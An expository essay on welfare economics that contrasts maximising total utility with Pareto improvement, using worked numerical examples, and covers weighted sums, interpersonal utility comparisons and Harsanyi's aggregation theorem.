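# Maximising total utility and making everyone better off: why they differ and when they coincide

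## Total gain and gain for everyone: the basic ideas

Welfare economics evaluates policies and institutions by how they affect the people who live under them. It has two long-standing tests for a change that affects many people. Under the first, a change is an improvement if everybody's gains add up to more than everybody's losses. Under the second, it is an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. A change that helps some people and harms none always raises the total, but a change can also raise the total while harming somebody, as an example with three people can show.

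Suppose three people each start with a utility of 5. Utility is a number representing how well an outcome serves a person. Here it represents well-being on one scale for all three, so a gain of 2 for one person is twice as large as a gain of 1 for another. As a group, they can stay where they are or move to one of three alternatives.

| Outcome | Utilities | Sum | Change for each person | Who loses? |
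|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | none | nobody |
| A | (6, 6, 6) | 18 | +1, +1, +1 | nobody |
| B | (14, 8, 1) | 23 | +9, +3, −4 | the third person |
| C | (12, 6, 4) | 22 | +7, +1, −1 | the third person |

B has the largest sum, but it leaves the third person with 1 instead of 5. Only A benefits everyone, and it has the smallest sum of the three alternatives. Under B, the first two people gain a total of 12, which outweighs the third person's loss of 4. The sum would be the same whoever bore the loss, and whether or not anyone compensated them.

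### The terms, checked on the example

The *baseline* is the outcome against which one measures gains and losses. In the example it is the status quo, (5, 5, 5), but it could instead be what would happen without an agreement. If that outcome is (5, 5, 0), then B makes all three people better off relative to it. A claim that a policy "benefits everyone" is therefore incomplete without a baseline.

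An option is *feasible* if the group can bring it about. All three would welcome (14, 8, 6), but it is not feasible because it is not on their list.

The *sum* is the total of the individual utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the utilitarian ranking as placing one option at least as high as another exactly when its total is at least as large. A *weighted sum* multiplies each person's utility by a fixed number, their weight, before adding. If the first two people have a weight of 1 and the third has a weight of 2, C ranks first with 26, against 24 for both A and B. If the third person's weight is 4, A ranks first with 36, against 34 for C and 26 for B. The lead passes from B to C at a weight of 4/3, and from C to A at 3. Equal weights are therefore also a choice, and in this example the choice of weights determines which option ranks first.

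A *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), is a change from the baseline that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is strict if everyone gains, as in the move to A. A move to (6, 5, 5), if it were feasible, would be a weak improvement, since two of the three people would stay at 5.

In *Pareto's Revenge*, the economist Ravi Kanbur (2005) gives a smaller example with the same structure. A reform raises the income of one of two equally poor people by 100 and lowers the other's by 30. At a cost of 10, the government could redesign the reform so that each gains 30. The total gain would fall from 70 to 60, but nobody would lose. Kanbur would choose the redesign, partly because he is reluctant to set one poor person's loss against another's gain and partly because losers fight reforms and sometimes block them.

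An outcome is *Pareto efficient* (many economists write "Pareto optimal") if no Pareto improvement on it is feasible. The start is not efficient, because A is a Pareto improvement on it, but A, B and C all are. From A, a move to either B or C hurts the third person. From B, any move hurts the first person, who has 14 there and less everywhere else. From C, a move to B hurts the third person and a move to A hurts the first. Efficiency depends on the whole list of options. If (12, 6, 5) were added, C would no longer be efficient, though C itself would be unchanged. The new option would also match B's total of 23 without harming anyone, so the conflict between the two tests can disappear when a better option is found.

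The *utility frontier* is the set of Pareto-efficient combinations of utilities that people can reach. In the example it has three points, A, B and C. Economists more often draw it for two people, with one person's utility along each axis, as Hindriks and Myles do in their textbook chapter *Optimality and Comparability*. Efficient outcomes form a downward-sloping curve, along which one person can gain only if the other loses, and inefficient outcomes lie inside it. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced the idea in 1943 and Paul Samuelson drew the curve independently in 1950, according to the HET Website's history *The Paretian System*.

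Suppose two people share ten units of a good, and each unit gives the first person 2 units of utility and the second person 1. The frontier is then a straight line from (20, 0) to (0, 10). If the first person has two units of the good, the second has six, and two go to waste, their utilities are (4, 6), a point inside the frontier. Using the wasted units without taking anything from either person is a Pareto improvement. Giving both to the first person leads to (8, 6), with a sum of 14, the highest possible without making the second person worse off. But the highest sum on the whole frontier is 20, at (20, 0), where the first person has all ten units and the second has none. The total is highest when the good goes to whoever gets the most utility from it, and that point can be far from the part of the frontier where both people are better off than before.

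### Improvement, efficiency and principle

Three ideas share Pareto's name and are easily confused. A Pareto improvement is a relation between two outcomes, while Pareto efficiency is a property of a single outcome, given what else is feasible. The *Pareto principle* requires a society, or someone judging on its behalf, to rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the weak Pareto principle. A strong version also covers cases in which some people are better off and the rest are as well off as before.

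Neither improvement nor efficiency implies the other. Moving to (6, 5, 5) would improve on the baseline, but the result would not be efficient while A is available. B and C are efficient but do not improve on the baseline. So calling an outcome efficient is modest praise. Kanbur recalls the economist Amartya Sen remarking in a seminar that a society can be Pareto optimal "and still be perfectly ..."

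The four outcomes in the example make six pairs, and the Pareto principle ranks only one of them, placing A above the start. In each of the other five pairs, one person prefers the first outcome and someone else prefers the second. These unranked pairs cannot all be treated as ties. If B tied with the start and A tied with B, A would also have to tie with the start, but A ranks above it. The principle therefore gives only a partial ranking, and the missing comparisons need some other basis.

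Ranking the options by total utility puts B first, then C, then A, then the start. Ranking them only by the utility of the worst-off person gives the order A, start, C, B, which moves B from first to last. Both rankings respect the Pareto principle in this example, because both put A above the start.

Choosing B therefore does not violate the Pareto principle, since there is no feasible option that all three people prefer to B. Anyone who objects to B because of what happens to the third person is making a stronger demand, that the chosen option be a Pareto improvement on the baseline. Unlike the Pareto principle, this demand gives the baseline a special status, and it needs its own defence.

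It is also a very hard demand to meet. In the 1930s a school of economists around Lionel Robbins held that they could, as economists, call a change an improvement only if it made nobody worse off, because any other judgment meant weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Most public policies hurt some group, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out, so the Pareto principle cannot be used to judge most of them. In Kanbur's experience of policy work, almost every intervention leaves somebody worse off.

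### Preference, well-being and money

The word "utility" has two meanings in economics, and the philosopher John Broome thinks the subject would have done better to keep them apart. In *Lessons from economics*, he distinguishes utility as a person's good, or well-being, from utility as a record of preference. In the preference sense, one thing has more utility for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it. The preferred thing need not be better for the person, since people can prefer an outcome because they are misinformed about it or because it is good for their children. The Pareto principle is ambiguous in the same way, because "everyone gains" may mean that everyone gets what they prefer or that everyone's life goes better.

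The difference matters even more for sums. If the numbers record only the order of a person's preferences, any other numbers in the same order will do equally well. In the example, the third person's utilities are 5 at the start, 6 in A, 1 in B and 4 in C. Squaring them gives 25, 36, 1 and 16, which express the same preferences. But the sums become 35 for the start, 48 for A, 23 for B and 34 for C, so B drops from first place to last. The sums change because they depend on how much each person gains or loses, but the verdicts about Pareto improvements stay the same because they depend only on the order of each person's preferences.

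Economists can get more than an order out of preferences by looking at how people choose between gambles. The results fix the relative size of the gaps between outcomes for one person. Broome warns that these numbers need not measure well-being. A person might reasonably think one good hour for certain is better than an even chance of two good hours or none, and the numbers would then reflect caution about risk as well as how good the hours are. The numbers also do not fix a common unit for different people, so adding them up requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss.

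A sum of money matches a sum of utilities only if an extra dollar adds the same utility whoever receives it. Kanbur's example of a dollar taken from a billionaire and given to a pauper shows how the standards differ. Total money stays the same, while total well-being very probably rises because the pauper needs the dollar more. The change is not a Pareto improvement, because the billionaire loses a dollar. Pareto distinguished money from utility in *The New Theories of Economics* (1897), where he reminded critics that consumers reckon in satisfaction while the entrepreneur counts in money. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, argue that the standard case for free trade still confuses the two by treating aggregate surplus, a money total, as if it were social welfare.

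### Bentham's total and Pareto's test

Several eighteenth-century writers, among them Francis Hutcheson and Cesare Beccaria, proposed judging laws by total happiness, but the English jurist Jeremy Bentham made the idea into a system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* recounts. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham called the community a "fictitious body" and its interest "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". A measure of government conforms to his principle of utility when its tendency to increase the community's happiness is greater than its tendency to diminish it. This definition allows for losses and requires only that the gains exceed them.

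Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces Pareto's test to an 1894 article in which Pareto set out to prove that free competition maximises the welfare of society. His first proof added up individuals' "ophelimities", his word for the power of things to satisfy a person's desires. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's ophelimities are not the same kind of quantity and cannot be added. Pareto reworked the proof, and by his *Manual* of 1906 he had a definition that needs no such addition, under which society is at a maximum when any small move away from its position benefits some people and harms others.

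"Maximum" was a poor word for this because it suggests a single best outcome. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell complained that Pareto had confused efficiency with the greatest social advantage. According to the HET Website, he argued that there are infinitely many Pareto-efficient allocations, and that the one competition produces need not be the one with the greatest social advantage. Pareto did not abandon totals entirely. Mornati notes that in a sociological article of 1913, he had the government choose weights for different citizens' gains and losses and take the weighted sum.

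## What a maximal sum does and does not guarantee

An outcome with the largest feasible value of Pareto's 1913 weighted sum always passes his efficiency test, even though the test was meant to avoid adding up different people's utilities.

An outcome with the largest feasible sum of utilities is Pareto efficient. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so it raises the sum. If the outcome were not efficient, some feasible Pareto improvement on it would have a larger sum, which is impossible. *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (2015) gives this argument for dividing goods among people and describes the result as well known.

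The argument works for any number of people, any list of options and either meaning of utility. It also works for a weighted sum if every weight is positive, because multiplying a gain by a positive number leaves it a gain. So someone who maximises the sum but badly misjudges how one person's utility compares with another's will still choose an efficient outcome.

A rise in total utility guarantees that at least one person gains, but others can still lose if their losses are smaller than the gains. The move from the start to B raised the total by 8 even though it harmed someone. Gains of 3, 3 and 2 would have produced the same total without harming anyone.

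The sum is not the only measure whose maximum is efficient. The same is true of any measure that goes up whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, such as the sum of the square roots of people's utilities. Even a planner who cares first about the worst-off person can choose an efficient division. *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* does this by choosing the division with the largest sum among those that are best for the worst-off.

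### The two-person picture

Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 100 units of a good, and each person's utility is the square root of the number of units they receive. At the baseline, Ann has 4 units, Ben has 64, and 32 are unused, so their utilities are (2, 8). If we plot Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 10, because the squares of their utilities add up to 100 when all the units are used.

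The outcomes that leave neither of them worse off lie above and to the right of the baseline. On the frontier, they form an arc from (6, 8), where Ann gets all the unused units, to about (2, 9.8), where Ben gets them.

Outcomes with the same sum lie on a straight line of slope −1, since one more unit of utility for Ann makes up for one less for Ben. The largest sum is on the outermost such line that still touches the feasible set. It touches at about (7.07, 7.07), where each person has 50 units of the good and the sum is about 14.14. This point is on the frontier, as the proof implies. But Ben's utility has fallen from 8 to 7.07, so the point is outside the region of Pareto improvements.

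That point does not depend on the baseline. If Ann had started with 40 units and Ben with 30, the equal division would have had the same sum but been better for both of them. Whether the point with the largest sum lies above and to the right of the baseline therefore depends on where people start.

### Finding weights for a chosen outcome

Unequal weights change the slope of the line. If Ben's utility has a weight of 4/3 and Ann's a weight of 1, the line has a slope of −3/4 and touches the frontier at (6, 8), where Ben keeps what he had. If the feasible set is closed and convex, every efficient point maximises some weighted sum in which no weight is negative, as Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) recall in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and closed if it includes its boundary.

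The picture shows why. No feasible point lies in the region of outcomes that are better for both people than a given efficient point. This region and the feasible set are both convex, so a straight line through the efficient point separates them. The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region of better outcomes, so neither weight can be negative. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights. With three people, a plane replaces the line.

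Without convexity the result can fail. Suppose the only possible utility pairs for two people are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The middle option is efficient, but it doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights. Its weighted sum is at most 8 times the larger weight, while one of the other options always scores 10 times the larger weight. If lotteries over these options are also allowed, and utilities are expected utilities, the feasible set becomes convex. A coin toss between the two extreme options then gives (5, 5), which is better for both people than (4, 4), so the middle option is no longer efficient.

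Weights of zero cause a different problem, because a maximal weighted sum can then leave goods wasted. In an example that Che and colleagues use, there is one unit each of two goods, say bread and wine. Ann wants only bread. Ben's utility is the square root of his bread plus his wine. With a weight of 1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, the maximum gives Ann all the bread, but the wine can go to either of them. Giving it to Ann wastes it without lowering the weighted sum.

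Strictly positive weights rule out such waste, but they also miss some efficient outcomes, such as the one that gives Ann all the bread and Ben all the wine. If 0.0001 units of bread move from Ann to Ben, his utility rises by the square root of that amount, 0.01, which is a hundred times her loss. However small Ben's weight is, moving a small enough amount of bread raises the weighted sum, so no pair of positive weights selects this outcome. Che and colleagues reach such outcomes by maximising in rounds. The planner might first do the best possible for Ann and then, among the outcomes that remain, maximise a sum in which both people have positive weights. They prove that an outcome is efficient exactly when it survives some finite series of rounds like this, with everyone's weight positive in the last one. The published version, *“Near” weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima*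 (2024), adds a one-round alternative with weights from the hyperreals, a number system that includes positive numbers smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. When the feasible set has only flat faces, as it does for lotteries over a finite list of options, one round with ordinary positive weights can select any efficient outcome.

This result is strong, but it gives little reason to prefer any particular outcome. Giving Ben 99 of the 100 units and Ann 1 also maximises a weighted sum, with Ben's utility weighted about ten times as heavily as Ann's.

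In the three-person example, weights of (1, 1, 4) select A, as would any weight above 3 for the third person. But to find such a weight, one has to decide on A first and then work out which weights select it. Someone who chose a weight of 2 without looking at the options would get C, which harms the third person.

Even a weight of 4 protects the third person only for this particular list of options. If C were (12, 6, 4.9) instead of (12, 6, 4), it would score 37.6 to A's 36, and the third person would still end up below 5. The same can happen with any fixed weights. If the third person's weight were 1,000, a gain of 1,001 for someone with a weight of 1 would outweigh the third person's loss of 1.

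Treutlein (2023) encounters this problem in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of how agents with different goals could compromise without being able to communicate. One earlier proposal was to rescale each agent's utilities to have the same variance and then maximise the sum. Treutlein constructs a game in which two players get (0, 0) if each does what is best for themselves. The highest rescaled sum is at (−1, 3), which leaves the first player worse off than with no compromise. No outcome in that game is better for both players than (0, 0), so it is not an entirely fair test of compromise in general. But the method still selects a deal, so it clearly does not ensure that everyone gains. Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly, for instance by maximising the product of the players' gains, and to work out the weights afterwards.

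Treutlein also shows that people who act separately must use the same weights if their choices are to be efficient. Suppose Ann could give Ben 2 more units of utility by giving up 1 of her own, and Ben could give Ann 1 more by giving up 1 of his. If both do so, Ann is as well off as before and Ben gains 1, so their original choices were not efficient. Opportunities like this remain when Ann and Ben maximise sums with different weights, at least if their options vary smoothly and their contributions add up.

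### Maximising the sum without letting anyone lose

A more direct way to protect people is to discard every option that leaves somebody below the baseline and choose the one with the largest sum from the rest. The chosen option is still Pareto efficient, because any Pareto improvement on it would also keep everyone at or above the baseline and would have a larger sum, so it would have been chosen instead.

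With a baseline of (5, 5, 5), this rule eliminates B and C and selects A. The guarantee therefore lowers the sum from 23 to 18. With these same options, the size of the reduction depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Options that leave nobody worse off | Largest sum among them | Cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5), the start | start, A | 18 | 5 |
| (6, 6, 6), option A | A | 18 | 5 |
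| (12, 6, 4), option C | C | 22 | 1 |
| (14, 8, 1), option B | B | 23 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 0), if there is no agreement | start, A, B, C | 23 | 0 |

When the baseline is efficient, as A, B and C are, the rule leaves everyone where they are. If the group is at B, the guarantee involves no loss, and it also keeps the third person at 1.

For Ann and Ben, the rule gives (6, 8), with a sum of 14 instead of 14.14. Ben is exactly at his limit and Ann is well above hers. Maximising a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for Ann and 4/3 for Ben, gives the same result. The extra 1/3 is the Lagrange multiplier on Ben's limit. Anyone strictly above their limit has a multiplier of zero and gets no extra weight.

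The multiplier is also the rate at which the best attainable value changes as the limit moves, so it measures how much of the sum is lost to the protection at the margin. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* explains this with a supporting line much like the one above. If Ben's limit falls from 8 to 7.9, the largest sum rises by about 0.03, roughly a third of the change in the limit. The weights here result from the calculation, and a different baseline would have produced different ones.

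Marcet and Marimon (2009) apply the same idea over time in *Recursive Contracts*. In one of their models, several people share their risks and invest together in a project that none of them could undertake alone. Anyone can leave and live on their own income from then on. A planner maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, subject to everyone being willing to stay in every period. Whenever a member is about to leave, their weight rises by the multiplier on their constraint. The increase lasts, so the member consumes more in that period and in many later ones. This is a smoother way to keep them than a single large payment. If nobody is ever tempted to leave, the weights do not change.

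Multipliers do not work on a list of options without lotteries, again because the list is not convex. At A the third person has 6, above the limit of 5, and the other two are also above their limits. All the multipliers would therefore be zero, leaving equal weights, which select B. If the group may use lotteries, and the limit of 5 applies to expected utility, the best choice is an even chance of A or C, which gives expected utilities of (9, 6, 5) and a sum of 20. The third person is now at the limit, with a multiplier of 2 and so a weight of 3, at which A and C tie. The guarantee now lowers the expected total by 3 instead of 5, but it is also weaker, since the third person has an even chance of ending up with 4.

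### When interests coincide

If everyone ranks the options in the same order, an option with a larger sum is better for everyone, so no constraint or compensation is needed. A larger sum means that at least one person is better off, and because everyone agrees on the order, everyone else is too. One example is partners who each own a fixed share of a firm's profit and care about nothing else.

The exact condition is slightly looser, because it allows for indifference. Moving to an option with a larger weighted sum never makes anyone worse off, whatever the positive weights, if and only if no two people rank any pair of options in opposite orders. If Ann prefers one option and Ben prefers the other, then with a large enough weight on Ann's utility, moving to her option raises the sum but makes Ben worse off.

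In the three-person example, the first two people meet this condition. The first ranks B highest, then C, then A, then the start, and the second agrees but is indifferent between C and A. If the group consisted only of these two, choosing the option with the higher total would never harm either of them. All the conflict comes from the third person, who ranks B last.

Maximising total utility and making everyone better off also lead to the same final choice when a single option is best for everyone. Such an option makes each person's utility as large as it can be, so it has the largest sum under any positive weights. Only such an option harms nobody whichever feasible option is the baseline, because each person must then like it at least as much as every alternative.

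This kind of agreement is more fragile than a shared ranking. Suppose two people can have utilities of (9, 9), (8, 2) or (4, 4). Both prefer (9, 9). If that becomes unavailable, (8, 2) has the larger sum, but moving there from (4, 4) halves the second person's utility.

### How far an efficient outcome can fall short

An outcome with the largest sum of utilities is always efficient, so a group that insists on efficiency loses no total utility if it picks the efficient outcome with the largest sum. If it accepts any efficient outcome, it can lose a great deal. In *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) work out how much it can lose when the goods cannot be split.

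In their model, each person values a bundle at the sum of the values of its goods, and values the whole collection at 1. They define the price of a property as the largest possible total utility divided by the largest total among divisions with that property. For efficiency, this price is 1. The *strong price* instead divides by the smallest total among those divisions. For efficiency, it is 3 with two people and grows in proportion to *n*² with *n* people.

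A case with two goods comes close to the limit for two people. The first person values the goods at 0.51 and 0.49, and the second values them at 0.99 and 0.01. If the first person gets the first good and the second person gets the other, the total is only 0.52. With a swap, the first person would lose 0.02 and the second would gain 0.98. The total would rise to 1.48, nearly three times as much. The original division is still efficient, because the swap would make the first person worse off. If that division is the baseline, the first person's slight preference is enough to block the swap, unless the second person can offer something in return.

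With more people, one person's slight preference can make a division efficient even when its total is far below the maximum. In the worst case that Bei and colleagues construct, each person after the first wants the good that the person before them holds. If every good moved to the next person, everyone except the first would gain almost the full value of the collection. The first person would lose a tiny amount, so the original division is efficient. With ten people, the total could be about 91 times as large.

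An efficient division cannot do much worse than that. Nobody's utility can exceed 1, so the largest total is at most *n*. In an efficient division, at least one person has 1/*n* or more, so the total is at least 1/*n*. Otherwise each person would value somebody else's bundle above their own. A chain from each person to someone they envy would eventually return to a person already in it, forming a circle. Everyone in that circle could take the bundle they envy, which would be a Pareto improvement, so the division would not be efficient. The ratio between the best total and the worst efficient one is therefore at most *n*², or 100 for ten people.

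These are extreme cases, and the figures depend on scaling each person's values to add up to 1. But efficient methods can also do poorly in practice. *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2020) cites evidence from universities that efficient ways of allocating courses do poorly on the share of students who get their first choice and on how high students rank the courses they receive. It also gives an example in which the goods are vaccines and each person's utility is their chance of survival. The sum of utilities is then the expected number of survivors, and two efficient ways of handing out the same doses can differ in how many people they save.

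## Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

In the vaccine example, the total has a clear meaning because everyone's utility is a chance of survival, so one person's extra percentage point is the same size as anyone else's. The effects of most policies have no such common unit. A new airport gives some people shorter journeys and others noisier nights, and anyone who adds up the effects has to decide how much one person's quiet is worth against another person's time, which the Pareto test does not require.

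### How a change of units affects the two tests

Suppose an economist switches to units a tenth of the original size to measure the third person's well-being in the three-person example. All of that person's numbers become ten times as large, as when a length is given in millimetres instead of centimetres, but nothing in the person's life has changed. In the last two columns of the table, the economist instead keeps the original units and moves the zero point, which adds 100 to each of the third person's numbers.

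| Outcome | Original utilities | Sum | Third person's numbers × 10 | Sum | Third person's numbers + 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (5, 5, 5) | 15 | (5, 5, 50) | 60 | (5, 5, 105) | 115 |
| A | (6, 6, 6) | 18 | (6, 6, 60) | 72 | (6, 6, 106) | 118 |
| B | (14, 8, 1) | 23 | (14, 8, 10) | 32 | (14, 8, 101) | 123 |
| C | (12, 6, 4) | 22 | (12, 6, 40) | 58 | (12, 6, 104) | 122 |

With the smaller units, moving from the start to A is still a Pareto improvement, and moving to B or C still harms the third person. As with the squared utilities earlier, this holds for any rescaling that keeps each person's outcomes in the same order. But A now has the largest total, and B, which used to have the largest, has the smallest.

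Multiplying the third person's numbers by 10 has the same effect on the sum as giving that person a weight of 10. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until we settle how one person's unit of utility compares in size with another's.

Adding 100 to each of the third person's utilities moves their zero point but leaves the ranking by total unchanged, because every total goes up by 100. Ranking by total therefore requires comparing differences in utility, such as judging that the third person's loss under B is smaller than the other two people's gains, but doesn't require judging whether the third person is worse off than the first. Ranking by the utility of the worst-off person requires comparisons of levels instead. Adding 100 to the third person's utilities raises the lowest utility in B to 8 and moves B from last place to first in that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy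 calls comparisons of differences "unit comparisons" and comparisons of levels "level comparisons".

In everyday life people mostly compare differences. The economist John Harsanyi's example is someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also points out that the two kinds of comparison are connected. Suppose we can measure the size of each person's own gains, and we know that Ann in a small flat is as well off as Ben in a large one, and that Ann with a garden is as well off as Ben with a balcony. Then Ann's gain from moving from her first situation to her second equals Ben's gain from moving from his first to his second. If that gain is not zero, it fixes an exchange rate between their units, so we can compare any gain of Ann's with any gain of Ben's.

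### Robbins's objection and the replies

Doubts about such comparisons are older than modern economics. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Bentham's remark that one man's happiness will never be another's, so that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, that for all we know one mind is a thousand times more susceptible than another. He added that if it were more susceptible in the same ratio in every direction, we could never discover the difference. This is because a person whose joys and pains were all a thousand times stronger would make the same choices.

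Lionel Robbins turned this doubt into a rule about what economists may say as scientists. Each of us can observe only our own satisfactions, so if two people disagree about which of them gains more, no observation can settle it. In a 1938 comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that his own comparisons were "more like judgments of value than judgments of verifiable fact", but he accepted that economists should explore what follows from them. He objected to presenting the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction as a finding of economics, when its justification was "more ethical than scientific". He described the practical implications of the disagreement as "very slender".

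Kenneth Arrow went further and held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". His impossibility theorem, first published in 1950, showed how restrictive this position is. When there are three or more options, no method can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking while meeting three further conditions. The method must respect the Pareto principle, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply copy one person's preferences.

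Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's gains more finely does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result if we still cannot compare gains between people. Much of the impossibility comes from ruling out such comparisons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, ranking outcomes by total utility meets all of Arrow's conditions once we can compare differences in utility between people, and ranking them by the utility of the worst-off person meets the conditions once we can compare levels.

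Sen also argued that comparisons can be useful without being exact. We do not need a precise measure of Nero's enjoyment of the burning of Rome to judge that it did not outweigh the other Romans' losses. The same is true of the three-person example. Suppose one of the third person's units is worth *r* of anyone else's. As the earlier weights showed, B has the largest total whenever *r* is below 4/3, so people who disagree about whether *r* is 0.5 or 1.2 can still agree on which total is largest. They need more precision only if they think *r* may be close to 4/3 or above it.

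In reply, Peter Hammond accepts much of what Robbins said. Hammond (1991) opens *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, a chapter on why and how such comparisons "are and should be made", by quoting Robbins's 1938 remarks. He defends an idealised utilitarianism that uses an explicitly ethical concept of utility. If comparisons are value judgements, public decision-makers can argue for them as they do for other value judgements.

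Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparisons of well-being between people as matters of fact. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Ng (1997) describes modern economists as strongly biased against them. In a 1975 paper, he had proposed a common unit, the smallest change in well-being that a person can notice. Francis Edgeworth assumed in 1881 that these steps are equal for everyone. Ng derived their equal importance from a majority principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if half the population notice a gain and the other half lose too little to notice. In the limiting case, where half the people gain one step and half lose one, the change is neutral.

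Two such changes among four people are enough for the result. First Ann and Ben go up a step while Cara and Dan go down a step. Then Ann and Cara go up a step while Ben and Dan go down a step. Ben and Cara are back where they began, Ann is up two steps and Dan is down two. Since both changes were neutral, the combined change is neutral too, so Ann's two-step gain counts exactly as much as Dan's two-step loss.

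The argument is valid, but the majority principle already treats a just noticeable change as equally important whoever experiences it. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that a person who notices finer differences then counts as gaining more from the same rise in income, because they experience it as more just noticeable changes.

Harsanyi answers Robbins that a judgement can be fallible and still be meaningful. People derive different amounts of satisfaction from the same things because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If psychological laws govern these effects, the same laws hold for everyone, and estimating another person's utility means estimating what those laws imply. We know the laws poorly, so we make mistakes, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from ours. Harsanyi admits that he might never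 be able to tell whether the admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or only deceive themselves, but he adds that few public decisions depend on cases that hard.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Even if we can compare gains and losses, it does not follow that we should add them up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) offers a derivation of the summing from premises that do not mention sums of different people's utilities. In Harsanyi's theorem, utility represents preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

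The first premise is that every individual's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. There are four of them:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: a person who ranks lottery X no lower than Y, and Y no lower than Z, also ranks X no lower than Z.
- Independence: if a person prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third lottery does not change the preference.
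- Continuity: if a person ranks three lotteries from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.

Together, these axioms imply that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If we give Ann's best outcome a utility of 1 and her worst 0, an outcome has a utility of 0.6 when she is indifferent between getting it for certain and having a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

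The second premise is that the ranking of lotteries by society, or by someone judging on its behalf, satisfies the same axioms. The third is the Pareto principle applied to lotteries. If every individual finds one lottery at least as good as another, the social ranking must place it at least as high, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, the social ranking must place it strictly higher.

These premises imply that society's utility for any outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The strength of the Pareto premise determines what the weights can be, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the premise requires only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is, some weights may be negative. For example, a society that ranked lotteries by the negative of total utility would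 satisfy this version. If society must also find a lottery at least as good whenever everyone does, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative. Under the full version above, they can all be chosen to be positive.

### The proof for two people

The proof is short if we assume, as Harsanyi at first did without saying so, that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Ben. This version follows Gustafsson and Kowalczyk.

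Ann's and Ben's utility scales each run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get their worst outcome, to 1, when both get their best. Let *w* be society's utility when Ann gets her best outcome and Ben his worst, and let *v* be society's utility when Ben gets his best and Ann her worst.

Suppose Ann gets an outcome with utility *a* while Ben gets his worst. Ann is indifferent between this and a lottery that gives her her best outcome with probability *a* and her worst otherwise. Ben is indifferent too, because he gets his worst outcome either way. By the Pareto principle, society is also indifferent, so its utility is *a* times *w*. Likewise, if Ben gets an outcome with utility *b* and Ann gets her worst, society's utility is *b* times *v*.

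The last step is to find society's utility, *x*, when Ann gets *a* and Ben gets *b* together. Compare two coin tosses:

- Shared luck: on heads Ann gets *a* and Ben gets *b*, and on tails both get their worst outcomes.
- Opposite luck: on heads Ann gets *a* and Ben gets his worst outcome, and on tails Ben gets *b* and Ann gets her worst.

Under either toss, Ann has an even chance of *a* or her worst outcome, and Ben has an even chance of *b* or his worst. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so society must be too. Society's expected utility is *x*/2 with shared luck and (*aw* + *bv*)/2 with opposite luck. Therefore *x* = *aw* + *bv*, so social utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities. For example, if *w* is 0.7 and *v* is 0.3, an outcome with utility 0.6 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben has a social utility of 0.42 + 0.15 = 0.57.

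The argument depends mainly on the comparison of the two tosses. Ann and Ben are each indifferent between them, so the Pareto premise rules out preferring the toss in which they have the same luck, as someone who dislikes inequality might.

### Why the theorem does not promise a gain for everyone

The Pareto premise favours one lottery over another only when nobody prefers the second, but the weighted sum also ranks options on which people disagree. So although the theorem starts from the Pareto principle, it doesn't prove that maximising a sum gives everyone what they want.

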